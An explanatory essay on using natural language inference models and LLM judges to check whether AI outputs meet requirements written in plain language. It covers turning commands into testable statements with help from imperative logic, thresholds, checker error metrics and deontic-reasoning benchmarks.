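# Checking AI outputs against natural-language requirements with entailment tests

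## What an entailment test is and how it becomes a requirement check

An entailment test checks whether one piece of text makes another true. Since the mid-2000s, computer scientists have built programs that run such tests, at first for search engines and question answering. The same programs can check the output of an AI system. People who deploy these systems write many of their requirements in ordinary language, such as "the shop's chatbot must state the refund limit" or "the health assistant must never give a dose." A requirement here is a sentence that specifies what an output must, must not or may contain or do. A computer cannot execute such a sentence directly, but it can estimate whether a statement of the required content follows from the output.

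### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

The premise is the text that the tester takes as given, and the hypothesis is the statement under test. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if the premise does neither. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the labels to their annotators with a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails "There are animals outdoors," contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," and leaves open whether some puppies are running to catch a stick.

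"Makes true" has a looser meaning here than in logic. By the standard definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This definition appears in *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), the contest guidelines of the US standards institute, NIST. In strict logic, the hypothesis must hold in every possible situation in which the text holds. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) goes through the cases where the two standards differ. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not strictly imply "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could have belonged to another country, but any reader who knows some geography draws the inference. Strict logic also allows inferences that a typical reader would not make. A text that contradicts itself strictly implies every statement, and a deep theorem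 follows from its axioms even if no ordinary reader could see how.

For a requirement check, the reader's standard is usually the right one, because a refund limit is stated so that the customer will know it. But "most likely true" is slightly too lenient. If a text says that John entered a raffle with a million tickets, he almost certainly lost, but the text does not tell us that he did. Korman and his co-authors therefore ask whether a reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, not just that it is probably true. Similarly, a reply that mentions "our standard terms" may make a 30-day limit very likely without stating it. They also define entailment relative to a group of readers, because a chemist can draw inferences from the name of a compound that a layperson cannot, so whoever sets up a check has to decide which group to use.

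Calling two sentences contradictory assumes that they concern the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two reports that a boat sank, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic, which conflict only if both are about the same boat. Similarly, a reply promising 60 days for furniture need not conflict with a 30-day limit on clothing. Whether two sentences conflict also depends on which point is being compared. In *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference*, Canby, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the sentences "Jack is working in the park" and "Jack is sleeping in the park", which contradict each other as wholes but agree on where Jack is. A hypothesis should therefore state the one point that the requirement is about and little else.

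### What an NLI model takes in and returns

A natural language inference (NLI) model is trained to label a premise and hypothesis as entailment, neutral or contradiction, with a probability for each label. A typical one is *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli*, which anyone can download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It reads the two texts together and computes a raw score for each label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a higher probability for "neutral" means a lower combined probability for the other two labels.

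The training data are large collections of short sentence pairs. Bowman and colleagues built the first big one, the Stanford corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 online workers saw photo captions and, for each, wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated this process to build MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone calls, government documents and fiction. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the annotators' label for each pair more probable. The Hugging Face model learned from 392,702 MultiNLI pairs and correctly labels 90% of the test pairs from the same genres.

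That figure is about as good as the data allow. Single annotators matched the majority label on MultiNLI 88.7% of the time. On SNLI, all five annotators agreed on only 58.3% of the pairs that Bowman's team rechecked. Agreement was weakest on neutral, the label a requirement check needs for detecting that an output doesn't address a requirement.

The figure does not cover text unlike the training pairs. The average premise has 14.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks) in SNLI and 22.3 in MultiNLI, so a ten-page contract is far longer than the premises the model was trained on, and long premises need special handling. NLI models also often miss what a text only implies. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) trained the same large model separately on several NLI corpora and tested it on statements that a text either expresses directly or only implies. The version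 trained on SNLI recognised 94.3% of the explicit entailments and 50.0% of the implied ones, and the version trained on MultiNLI recognised 96.5% and 52.8%. Training on a corpus of deliberately difficult pairs raised the implied figure to 71.4%. A chatbot that writes "You bought it on 1 March, so the 31st is your last chance to get your money back" has told the customer about the limit, but an ordinary NLI model may well miss it.

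### From probabilities to a verdict

For example, the requirement "state that refunds end after 30 days" is a command, which is neither true nor false, so the tester rewrites it as a statement, "Refunds end after 30 days", and uses that as the hypothesis. The chatbot's reply is the premise. The table shows three replies with invented but realistic probabilities. A reply passes if its entailment probability is at least 0.9.

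| Reply (premise) | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We give refunds for 30 days after purchase and none after that." | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Pass |
| "We give refunds for 60 days after purchase and none after that." | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 | Fail: wrong limit |
| "Please bring your receipt to any of our shops." | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | Fail: no limit given |

The third reply omits something the requirement calls for. It fails here only because the rule requires entailment. A rule that looked for contradictions would pass it, and so would a rule that asks whether entailment is more probable than contradiction, since 0.03 is more than 0.02. Mersinias and Mahowald (2023), in *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?*, used that comparison for a different purpose, steering a text generator. They also found that an NLI model labelled GPT-3's text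 neutral towards its prompt 84% to 86% of the time. Most pairs of ordinary sentences neither entail nor contradict each other, so the treatment of neutral will decide a large share of verdicts.

Some models have no neutral label. In an example from one Hugging Face model card, the premise is a news sentence saying that the footballer Kyle Walker will stay on as captain after reports about his private life, and the hypothesis is that he has a personal issue. The model outputs 0.708 for entailment and 0.292 for contradiction, with no label for the possibility that the sentence leaves the matter open. Removing the neutral column from the refund table and rescaling the other two scores gives the silent reply 0.60 for entailment, which passes at a threshold of 0.5.

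The threshold has to be set empirically. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for spotting unsupported statements in generated text, tuned it on one set of human-labelled examples and measured accuracy on another. The NLI model's probability should not be read as its literal chance of being right. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tested this on FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia. The model was right 98.47% of the time when its confidence was above 0.99, but only about 68% of the time when its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95. On scientific claims, it was right 90.09% of the time even when its confidence was above 0.99. The 0.9 threshold in the refund example therefore might be much too lax, though it looks strict.

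### Which text is the premise

Entailment is directional. "Dogs are running through a field" entails "Animals are outdoors," but the second sentence doesn't entail the first, because the animals might be cows. Swapping the premise and hypothesis therefore changes what the test checks.

When the output is the premise and the requirement is the hypothesis, the test checks whether the output meets the requirement. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) used this direction in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* to sort texts into categories that had no training examples. They filled in templates to make sentences such as "this text is about sports" or "the people there need shelter", then tested whether each text entailed the sentence, counting neutral as a no. A requirement check works the same way, with the requirement in place of the category sentence.

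When the source document is the premise and the output is the hypothesis, the test checks whether the source supports the output. *TRUE* used the test in this direction. In one of its examples, a news report gives a person's age at death as 92, but the summary gives it as 87.

Suppose the shop's policy page reads, "Refunds end after 30 days. To get one, bring your receipt to any of our shops." A chatbot replies, "Refunds end after 30 days, and we pay the return postage." The reply entails the required statement, so it passes the requirement check. But the policy page does not entail the reply, because it doesn't mention postage. The postage promise is an addition, a claim in the output that the requirement or source does not support. Papers also call this hallucination. The receipt reply from the table has an omission instead, because the policy page fully supports it but it leaves out the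 30-day limit. A neutral result therefore indicates an omission when the output is the premise and an addition when the source is the premise.

The premise and hypothesis are easy to swap by accident. The Hugging Face model trained on MultiNLI takes the premise first, but the card for the model without a neutral label puts the hypothesis first.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

To find out how good a checker is, people label a set of outputs by hand and compare the checker's results with their labels. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) describe a set of 1,000 outputs from their work at Meta, 83 of which violated a safety rule.

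| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 83 bad outputs | 63 | 20 |
| 917 good outputs | 133 | 784 |

Recall is the share of bad outputs that the checker catches, 63 of 83, or 76%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, 63 of 196, or 32%. The other 133 flags are false alarms, covering 14.5% of the good outputs. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 84.7%, but a checker that passed every output would score 91.7% without catching any bad ones.

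Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It is the average of the share of good items passed (85.5% here) and the share of bad items caught (76%), so this checker scores 81%. The checker that passes everything scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. Collot's team compared this checker with a second one that raised fewer false alarms but caught only 57% of the violations. The second checker had higher accuracy (90% to 85%) but lower balanced accuracy (75% to 81%).

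Their argument for balanced accuracy is about comparing AI systems. A checker's measured violation rate is recall times the true rate, plus the false-alarm rate times the share of good outputs. In the example, the measured rate is 19.6% and the true rate is 8.3%. If two systems' true rates differ by 10 points, their measured rates will differ by about 6 points, because this checker's recall minus its false-alarm rate is 0.61. Balanced accuracy rises and falls with that number, so a checker with a higher score shows real differences more clearly.

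Precision still matters, because someone who has to read every flag will find that two out of three are wrong and may soon stop reading them. But precision also depends on which outputs we call positive. If we count the good outputs as positives, the same checker has a precision of 97.5%, since 784 of the 804 outputs it passed were fine, while its balanced accuracy is still 81%.

### LLM judges

The other common checker is an LLM judge. The tester gives a general language model the requirement and the reply, and asks whether the reply meets the requirement. A judge can handle long texts and instructions that can't be expressed as a pair of sentences. It needs no special training, but it costs more per verdict than a small NLI model.

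Current judges do well on clear yes-or-no questions. *DocScope* (2026) compared five of them with human verdicts on whether statements were factually consistent. Agreement ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models on whether a source supported a claim. The cost of a verdict varied 49-fold and did not predict accuracy. When the models were wrong, they mostly rejected claims that the source did support, which would mean false alarms in a requirement check.

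The neutral problem also affects judges. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), judges checked 300 claims that had sufficient evidence, but could answer that there was not enough information. A model with 9 billion parameters gave that answer 93 times and was right on 186 claims. A model of the same family three times its size gave it 151 times and was right on 156. Much of the apparent difference in skill between two judges may come from how readily they decline to decide.

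Evidence is mixed on which kind of checker is better. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) planted growing numbers of errors in correct answers and found that judges generally tracked the errors less well than a pipeline in which a language model split the answer into sentences and an NLI model labelled each one. Its judges included a small open model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to today's strongest judges. The two can also be combined. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* accepted an NLI model's label when its confidence was above 0.99 and sent the remaining claims to a language model. The NLI model alone handled 261 of 659 FEVER claims, and the combination was slightly more accurate than the language model alone.

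## Turning commands and obligations into statements that can be tested

Commands such as "Cite a source" are neither true nor false, so no reply can entail them, even one that obeys them. The tester in the refund example therefore tested a statement instead. Philosophers have argued since the 1930s about what such a replacement preserves, and some of their puzzles correspond to mistakes that a tester can easily make.

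### Jørgensen's dilemma

In 1938, the philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen set out a problem with drawing inferences from commands. By the usual definition, an inference is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false, so only sentences that can be true or false can take part in one. Commands are neither, yet people draw conclusions from them all the time. Vranas (2010), in *Imperatives, Logic of*, imagines a restaurant sign that forbids entry to anyone without both a reservation and proper dress. If a well-dressed guest asks why she can't go in without a reservation, "it follows from what the sign says" is a good answer. So either such inferences are not logic, or logic must work with something other than truth.

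Hansen's *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* shows why it doesn't help to treat commands as true or false. "Cite a source" might be short for "I order you to cite a source," which is true whenever the speaker means it. But if every seriously meant command is true, then each follows from any other, so "Shut the door" implies "Cite a source."

Hansen's own explanation starts from the purposes of descriptions and commands. A description is supposed to match the world, so if the two differ, the description is wrong. If the world doesn't match a command, the fault lies with whoever should have acted. A requirement check depends on this difference, because it treats a mismatch between a reply and a requirement as a fault in the reply, not in the requirement.

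### Satisfaction in place of truth

The standard response to the dilemma is to judge commands by whether they are satisfied instead of whether they are true. You satisfy "Don't enter" by staying out and violate it by going in. Walter Dubislav, whose proposal Jørgensen endorsed, called his method a trick. It is to describe the state of affairs the commander wants in an ordinary sentence, draw inferences from that sentence, and turn the conclusion back into a command. "Thou shalt not kill" becomes "No human being kills any other human being." Since Cain and Abel are human beings, it follows that Cain does not kill Abel, which turns back into the command "Cain shall not kill Abel."

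*On the Logic of Imperatives* (Hofstadter and McKinsey, 1939) presents a formal system that later writers call the logic of satisfaction. In this system, command B follows from command A if satisfying A always satisfies B. The system covers only "fiats," which name nobody to carry them out, such as "Let there be light!", and not "directives," such as "Henry, don't forget to stop at the grocery!" A tester can treat most requirements on AI outputs as fiats. "Cite a source" becomes "let the reply contain a source," and it doesn't matter which component of the system put the source there.

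Vranas discusses the difference between satisfying an order and obeying it, which means satisfying it on purpose. Someone who leaves the room because he wants to, without having heard the order to get out, has satisfied the order but not obeyed it. An entailment test on the output detects only satisfaction, so a chatbot that cites sources in every reply will pass whether or not it was instructed to.

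A requirement's satisfaction statement is the declarative sentence that is true exactly when the requirement has been met. Hansen calls the claim that every command has such a statement Weinberger's Principle. He finds almost universal agreement on it, even among philosophers who deny that reasoning about commands reduces to reasoning about facts. Without a satisfaction statement, nobody could understand what a command requires or tell whether someone had carried it out.

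Philosophers still disagree about whether one command can follow from another. Hansen argues that none can. One of his objections is that the logic of satisfaction also seems to allow the absurd inference from "Shut the door" to "The door is shut," because the door is shut whenever someone has satisfied the command. The objection doesn't apply to a requirement check, because the tester infers nothing from the requirement. The premise is the reply and the hypothesis is the satisfaction statement, and both can be true or false.

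### Ross's paradox

In 1941 the Danish philosopher Alf Ross pointed out that "Post the letter or burn it" follows from "Post the letter" in the logic of satisfaction, because anyone who posts the letter satisfies both commands. This sounds wrong, because someone who received only the second command could burn the letter and claim to have obeyed. Vranas thinks people's intuitions about the case conflict. He explains the conflict by distinguishing weaker and stronger ways a reason can support a command, and the inference is valid only for the weaker kind of support.

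The hypothesis has to be true in exactly the cases where the reply meets the requirement. A hypothesis that merely follows from the requirement is too weak. Suppose the requirement is "Cite a peer-reviewed source" and the tester shortens the hypothesis to "The reply cites a source." Every reply that meets the requirement entails this hypothesis, but so does a reply that cites only a blog. A hypothesis that is too strong, such as one that also mentions a page number, fails good replies.

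Some requirements contain an "or," such as "give the price in euros or dollars." *Imperative inference and practical rationality* notes that inferring one option from such a command seems valid if the conclusion is a permission, but not if it is a command. The reply may use euros, but it doesn't have to. The tester should therefore keep both options, joined by "or," in one hypothesis, or test each option separately and pass the reply if it entails either.

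Vranas has defended inferences between commands against two other attacks. One is Bernard Williams's 1963 argument that "Sing" doesn't permit dancing without singing, whereas "Sing or dance" does, so anyone who moves from the first command to the second has changed their mind rather than drawn an inference. Vranas replies that a person can change their mind and draw an inference at once. In his example, an examiner asks for any two answers out of three, then changes his mind and rules out answering the first and last questions together. The examiner concludes that students must answer either the first two or the last two, which is a good inference.

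The other objection is that such inferences exist but are useless, because we can always replace them with inferences between descriptions, such as "You will sing, so you will sing or dance." Vranas answers that algebra can replace geometry too, but geometry is often more straightforward. This is a fair defence of imperative logic for people, but NLI models were trained mostly on descriptions, so inferences between descriptions are the more natural choice for them.

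*New Foundations for Imperative Logic II* (Vranas, 2011) describes two properties of commands that can take the place of truth. A command can be obeyed, and it can be binding, meaning there is a reason to obey it. A requirement check tests only whether the command was obeyed. The people who wrote the requirement are the ones to judge whether the shop was right to demand a source in every reply.

### Why the hypothesis should not contain "must"

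Rewriting "Cite a source" as "The reply must cite a source" produces a declarative sentence but doesn't solve the problem, because the new sentence states that a duty exists, and an ordinary reply gives no evidence of that. Vranas points out that "You must run," unlike "Run," entails that there is a reason for you to run.

Suppose a chatbot replies, "Canberra is the capital of Australia, according to the Encyclopaedia Britannica." The reply cites a source but doesn't show that it had to, so the correct label for the hypothesis "The reply must cite a source" is neutral, and a good reply fails. If the chatbot instead replies, "I have to cite a source for everything I tell you, but I can't find one," the reply entails that hypothesis and passes without citing anything. With the hypothesis "The reply cites a source", the first reply passes and the second fails, as they should.

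Rewriting commands with "should" is useful for working out what a speaker is arguing for. For this purpose, Jo, Visser and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation*, looked at 191 imperatives from the 2016 US presidential debates and online discussions of them, and found that 74% kept their meaning when rewritten with "should." Someone who demands "Stop raising the sales tax" is arguing that the increases should stop, but a tester needs to know whether they have stopped.

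Jo and colleagues also found imperatives that aren't requests. For example, "Look how bad the system is" asserts that the system is bad. Companies' instructions for chatbots can contain similar sentences. "Remember that our shop closes at six" may be there only to supply a fact, in which case the tester shouldn't turn it into a requirement.

Turning a requirement into a hypothesis removes only the chatbot's duty. For example, "Tell customers that they must bring a receipt" gives one duty to the chatbot and another to the customers. The reply has to convey the customers' duty, so the hypothesis is "Customers must bring a receipt."

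### Rewriting five kinds of requirement

The basic procedure is the same for every requirement:

1. Remove the words that command, forbid or permit, and write down which of these they did. The tester needs this later to interpret the label.
2. Move any condition or exception into a hypothesis of its own.
3. Replace pronouns and phrases such as "our limit" with what they refer to. The model receives only the premise and the hypothesis, so it can't look them up.
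4. Write what remains as a plain statement.

Removing the command from "Please give customers our refund limit" leaves "our refund limit," which the tester has to look up in the policy. If the limit is 30 days, the hypothesis is "Refunds end after 30 days," and the reply has to entail it.

A prohibition needs a positive hypothesis. "Never give a dose" becomes "The reply gives a dose of a medicine," and entailment counts as a violation. Texts rarely mention what they leave out, so if the test instead required entailment of "The reply does not give a dose," a reply about the pharmacy's opening hours might well come out as neutral and fail. The positive version fits Vranas's definition of a command's negation, in which whatever satisfies the command violates its negation, and vice versa. "Give a dose" and "Don't give a dose" can therefore share one hypothesis, with pass and fail swapped.

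A permission such as "You may offer a voucher" gives the hypothesis "The reply offers a voucher," but a reply complies whether or not it entails this, so there is nothing to test unless the permission makes an exception to a prohibition. Under the rule "Offer no discounts, but you may offer a voucher when a parcel is lost," the tester needs to know whether the discount is a voucher and whether a parcel was lost, to avoid flagging a permitted voucher as a violation.

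A conditional duty needs two hypotheses, often with different premises. For the requirement "If the customer reports chest pain, tell them to call an ambulance," the tester first checks whether the customer's message entails "The customer has chest pain." If it does, the tester checks whether the reply entails "The customer should call an ambulance." The second hypothesis keeps "should" because it is part of the advice to the customer.

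On Vranas's account, a conditional command has three possible outcomes. You satisfy "If it rains, run" by running in the rain, violate it by not running in the rain, and avoid it on a dry day, when you neither satisfy nor violate it. Some philosophers say instead that you satisfy it on dry days, and the choice makes a large difference to reported results. Suppose a chatbot must tell customers to call an ambulance if they report chest pain. Of 1,000 customers, 50 report chest pain, and the chatbot tells 30 of them to call an ambulance. It complies 98% of the time if the other 950 conversations count as satisfying the command, but 60% of the time if they are excluded.

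The logic of satisfaction also gives odd results for conditional commands, as Vranas shows with a rule for university applicants: "If your GRE score is at least 600, apply." Readers would conclude that people with at least 700 should apply. But an applicant with 650 who applies satisfies the original rule but only avoids the one about 700, so the inference fails. The inference to "If your score is at least 500, apply" goes through, although the original rule doesn't cover someone with 550. The tester should therefore take the condition from the requirement exactly as written, because a narrower condition misses violations and a broader one creates false ones. Conditional commands are difficult enough that Fine develops a separate logic for them in *Compliance and Command III*.

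When a duty has an exception, the tester checks the exception first. For "Cite a source unless the customer asks for a joke," the tester checks whether the customer's message entails "The customer asks for a joke." If it does, the duty doesn't apply. Otherwise, the tester checks whether the reply entails "The reply cites a source."

The tester should not rewrite "Cite a source unless the customer asks for a joke" as "If the customer does not ask for a joke, cite a source" and then require the message to entail the condition. The two rules are logically equivalent, but customers seldom mention what they are not asking for, so the condition would come out as neutral in most conversations and the duty would hardly ever apply. With "unless," the duty still applies when the message doesn't mention the exception.

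If an exception has several parts, the tester has to check how they combine. The sign in Vranas's restaurant example lifts the ban only for guests who have a reservation and are properly dressed, so both hypotheses need to be entailed. Only a stronger reading of the sign also guarantees these guests entry. The choice of reading matters most when someone translates a policy into formal logic.

### Statements about the text and about the world

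A testable statement can be about the reply itself, such as "The reply cites a source", or about something the reply describes, such as a shop whose "Refunds end after 30 days". Yin, Hay and Roth's text classifier used both types of template, with "this text is about sports" describing the text and "the people there need shelter" describing the situation in it.

Yin and colleagues filled each template once with the category's name and once with its dictionary definition, and assigned the category if the text entailed either version. For "shelter," the definition was "a structure that provides privacy and protection from danger." They also suggested that people could write more natural hypotheses, such as "the people there are starving" in place of "the people there need food." A tester can likewise word a requirement in several ways and accept a reply that entails any of them. This catches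 more of the replies that state the required content, but each extra wording also raises the risk that the model will find an entailment that isn't there.

Whether a hypothesis describes the reply's text or the world affects what the check can detect. If a reply gives the refund limit as 60 days, it entails "The reply states a refund limit" but contradicts "Refunds end after 30 days." A hypothesis about the text can therefore show that a limit is present, but it takes one about the world to show whether the limit is correct.

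The choice matters for prohibitions too. The reply "My neighbour takes 400 mg, but I can't recommend a dose for you" mentions a dose but doesn't entail "The customer should take 400 mg." A tester who wants to keep all dose figures from customers should use a hypothesis about the text. If the aim is only to prevent medical advice, a hypothesis about the world avoids a false alarm on this reply.

What a reply leaves out also affects the two types of hypothesis differently. If a reply doesn't mention refunds, "Refunds end after 30 days" is neutral, because the reply leaves the limit open. But "The reply states a refund limit" is false, so a careful reader would label it a contradiction. An NLI model may not, because in much of its training data both sentences describe the same scene and neither is about the other. For hypotheses about the text, it is safer to treat neutral and contradiction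 alike, as Yin's team did. For hypotheses about the world, the two labels are worth keeping separate, because they distinguish a reply that omits the limit from one that gets it wrong.

### From label to verdict

The same label can mean a pass under one requirement and a violation under another. In the last two rows of the table, the label applies to the condition or exception, which the tester checks first.

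| Requirement | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must state X | X | Pass | Violation (omission) | Violation (wrong content) |
| Must not state Y | Y | Violation | Pass | Pass |
| Must not deny X | X | Pass | Pass | Violation |
| May state Z | Z | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| If C, must state X | C | Now test X | Duty does not apply | Duty does not apply |
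| Must state X unless E | E | Duty does not apply | Now test X | Now test X |

A reply that doesn't state X violates "must state X," satisfies "must not state X," and can't breach a permission to state X. The effect of a model's mistakes therefore depends on the requirement. Havaldar's team found that NLI models often miss what a text only implies. If a model misses an implied refund limit that the reply must state, it raises a false alarm, which someone who reads the reply will notice. If it misses an implied dose that the reply must not state, the forbidden reply passes and probably nobody looks at it again.

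Commands and prohibitions may need different thresholds. Suppose the entailment probability is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.9. A reply that must state X fails, which is the cautious result, but a reply that must not state Y passes even though the estimated probability that it states Y is above one half. For a serious prohibition, the tester might set the threshold at 0.3 and accept more false alarms.

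A good reply will usually fail an entailment test that uses the raw instruction as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis, because an instruction seldom contains the information in the reply. For example, "Name the capital of Australia" does not entail "The capital of Australia is Canberra," so the correct label is neutral even though the reply follows the instruction.

Mersinias and Mahowald used an NLI model to compare GPT-3's text with its prompts. The NLI model labelled most of the text neutral, and the share was even higher among passages in which human annotators had found no errors, at 95% when GPT-3 wrote with low randomness and 92% with high randomness. At low randomness, the NLI model labelled 29% of the redundant passages as entailed, compared with 3% of the correct ones.

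They then generated new text with GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and kept only sentences with a neutral probability above 0.85. On a five-point scale, annotators rated this text 0.54 points higher than GPT-J's unfiltered output at low randomness and 0.70 points higher at high randomness. Both models are now old, but the reason for these results isn't specific to them. Useful text adds something to what came before it. If a check used the instruction as the premise and required entailment, most good replies would fail, and some of the replies that passed would only repeat the instruction.

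### How models handle "shall," "may" and "must"

Rewriting a requirement removes the wording that places a duty on the chatbot, but keeps words such as "must" and "may" when they are part of the content. A reply saying customers "may bring a receipt" shouldn't pass a check for "Customers must bring a receipt." Experiments on contract clauses and on language models give some idea of how well a checker can tell the two apart.

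In *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses*, Ichida and Meneguzzi (2020) trained a small NLI model on the Stanford captions, where it reached 82.1% accuracy on the test pairs. They then ran it on pairs of conflicting contract clauses, testing each pair in both directions. A duty to deliver goods normally implies permission to deliver them, but not the reverse, so the entailment score should be high from "shall" to "may" and low from "may" to "shall."

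| Clause pair | Entailment, stronger to weaker | Entailment, weaker to stronger |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier "shall" or "may" deliver the products | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| A buyer "shall" or "may" be responsible for property taxes | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| A company "will" or "may" keep the originals | 0.59 | 0.91 |

The model was clearly right only on the delivery pair. It scored the invalid direction almost as high as the valid one in the tax pair, and higher in the pair with "will". Ichida and Meneguzzi suspect that this is because the training captions are all in the present tense. The model also gave an entailment score of 0.92 to two clauses that place an arbitration in different cities, Tampa and St. Petersburg, Florida. It seems to have relied mainly on modal verbs and negation words rather than on what the clauses were about.

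The paper gives selected examples but no overall accuracy on the clauses, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. The model was also weak for its time, since a larger one of similar design had reached 89.9% on the same captions. The paper is still a useful warning about models trained only on descriptions of photos. Work on whole contracts has since switched to training on data from actual agreements.

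*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five general language models more systematically. Its problems are based on the deontic square, which shows how obligation and permission relate in standard deontic logic. Whatever is obligatory is also permitted, and whatever is forbidden is not obligatory. "You must do it" contradicts "you may leave it undone," and "you may do it" contradicts "you must not do it."

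The researchers wrote 640 problems in 11 patterns, 360 of them valid and 280 invalid by their answer key. Some problems fitted common sense, some went against it and some used made-up words. For each problem, the model had to answer "entailment" or "non-entailment." The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with no examples in the prompt and with one solved example of each pattern.

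| Inference | Expected answer | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Must" to "may" | Entailment | 57% | 82% |
| "Not permitted" to "not required" | Entailment | 100% | 100% |
| "Not permitted" to "must not" | Entailment | 72% | 90% |
| "Must do A" to "must do A or B" (Ross) | Non-entailment | 40% | 100% |

The top two rows are logically equivalent, so a consistent reasoner would score the same on both. Part of the gap comes from the wording, because one of the benchmark's phrases for permission is "can choose to." Given the premise that you must look after your health, GPT-4o rejected the conclusion that you can choose to do so, on the grounds that a duty leaves no choice. Many people would agree. Testers should express permission with "is permitted to," which doesn't suggest that the action is optional.

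The result on "not permitted" matters more for requirement checks, because a tester might make this rewording without thinking. GPT-4o rejected it in more than a quarter of the problems when it had no examples, and was right only 32% of the time when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. A checker may therefore fail to match a policy page with a hypothesis that expresses the same prohibition in different words, so it's safer to copy the policy's wording.

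The answer key for Ross's pattern follows ordinary intuition and marks the inference as invalid, but standard deontic logic counts it as valid. GPT-4o scored 40%, and the 60% of its answers scored as errors were correct under standard deontic logic. The jump to 100% after a single example shows that it can adopt the answer key's convention, not that its reasoning improved. If any requirement depends on how "or" is treated, the prompt for an LLM judge should therefore include an example of the intended treatment.

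The benchmark also covers free choice, the step from "You may travel to Japan or France" to "You may travel to Japan." Most people accept this step, although it is invalid in standard deontic logic. According to the paper's discussion, the models mostly accepted it too. They also tended to accept the reverse step, from "You may eat cake" to "You may eat cake or cookies," which the answer key marks as invalid. GPT-4o scored 90% on one step and 57% on the other, but the paper's detailed results and discussion conflict over which score belongs to which step.

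GPT-4o was also more accurate on problems that fitted common sense (94%) than on those that went against it (72%). Company rules sometimes go against common sense, and a checker may do worse on those. In a separate set of problems about conditional duties, GPT-4o had particular trouble with arguments of this form: first-year students must submit assignments, Mia is not a first-year student, so Mia doesn't have to submit assignments. The conclusion doesn't follow, because another rule might still require her to submit them. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may well score higher.

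Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether words such as "must" lead models to see obligations where there are none. They took 445 everyday sentences that express no obligation and made versions with "must," "ought to," "should" or "have to." They then asked models whether each sentence was "deontic" (expressed an obligation). GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the versions with a modal word. It also answered yes for 98% of negated versions, such as those with "must not."

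People also react to these words, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding a modal word to everyday sentences raised the average human rating from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90.

Park and colleagues call this a bias, but their question is ambiguous. "You must try this cake" has the grammatical form of an obligation even though nobody is obliged to eat cake, so "yes" is a defensible answer. When they asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases," GPT-4o and two other models answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without modal words. Other models' answers still depended on the modal words. In 110 scenarios where someone could not fulfil an obligation, adding modal words made little difference to whether models answered that the person still had to comply.

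Better prompts also reduced the effect. Without examples, six models labelled an average of 88% of the everyday sentences containing a modal word as obligations. The average fell to 28% when the prompt included two positive and two negative examples and an instruction to explain the reasoning. The models still recognised 95% of the sentences that did express obligations.

These findings are another reason to test "The reply cites a source" rather than "The reply must cite a source," since leaving out "must" prevents the word from affecting an LLM judge's verdict. When a modal word has to stay, as in "Customers must bring a receipt," the tester can run the check on a reply that contains "must" and again on a copy that uses "may" instead. If both pass, the checker is matching the topic without distinguishing an obligation from a permission.

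## Restaurant descriptions: testing both directions to separate omissions from additions

"State the refund limit" requires one fact and doesn't restrict the rest of the reply. Programs that turn database records into descriptions often have a stricter requirement, to state all the facts in the record and nothing else. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, checked this by running the entailment test in both directions on the same text, once to find omissions and once to find additions.

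### Turning a record into sentences

An NLI model takes sentences as input, but the records in these experiments are lists of triples such as "Blue Spice | area | riverside", which give a subject, a property and a value. Dušek and Kasner therefore wrote a template for each property. The template for "area" turns this triple into "Blue Spice is located in the riverside," which is clumsy but clear enough for the model.

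Eight templates were enough for the restaurant records, which come from the E2E dataset. The WebNLG dataset covers many more topics, including universities, dishes and comic-book characters. Its templates were made by removing the names from human-written sentences that each expressed a single fact, with one picked at random if a property had several. The experiments also included a single crude template for everything, "The (property) of (subject) is (value)," which produces sentences such as "The area of Blue Spice is riverside."

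### The two checks

To find omissions, the method uses the whole text as the premise and tests each fact as a hypothesis. A fact counts as omitted if entailment isn't the most probable label. To find additions, the method joins all the facts into one premise and tests the whole text as the hypothesis. The text counts as containing an addition if entailment isn't the most probable label. Dušek and Kasner used a RoBERTa NLI model trained on MultiNLI and gave it no further training on restaurants.

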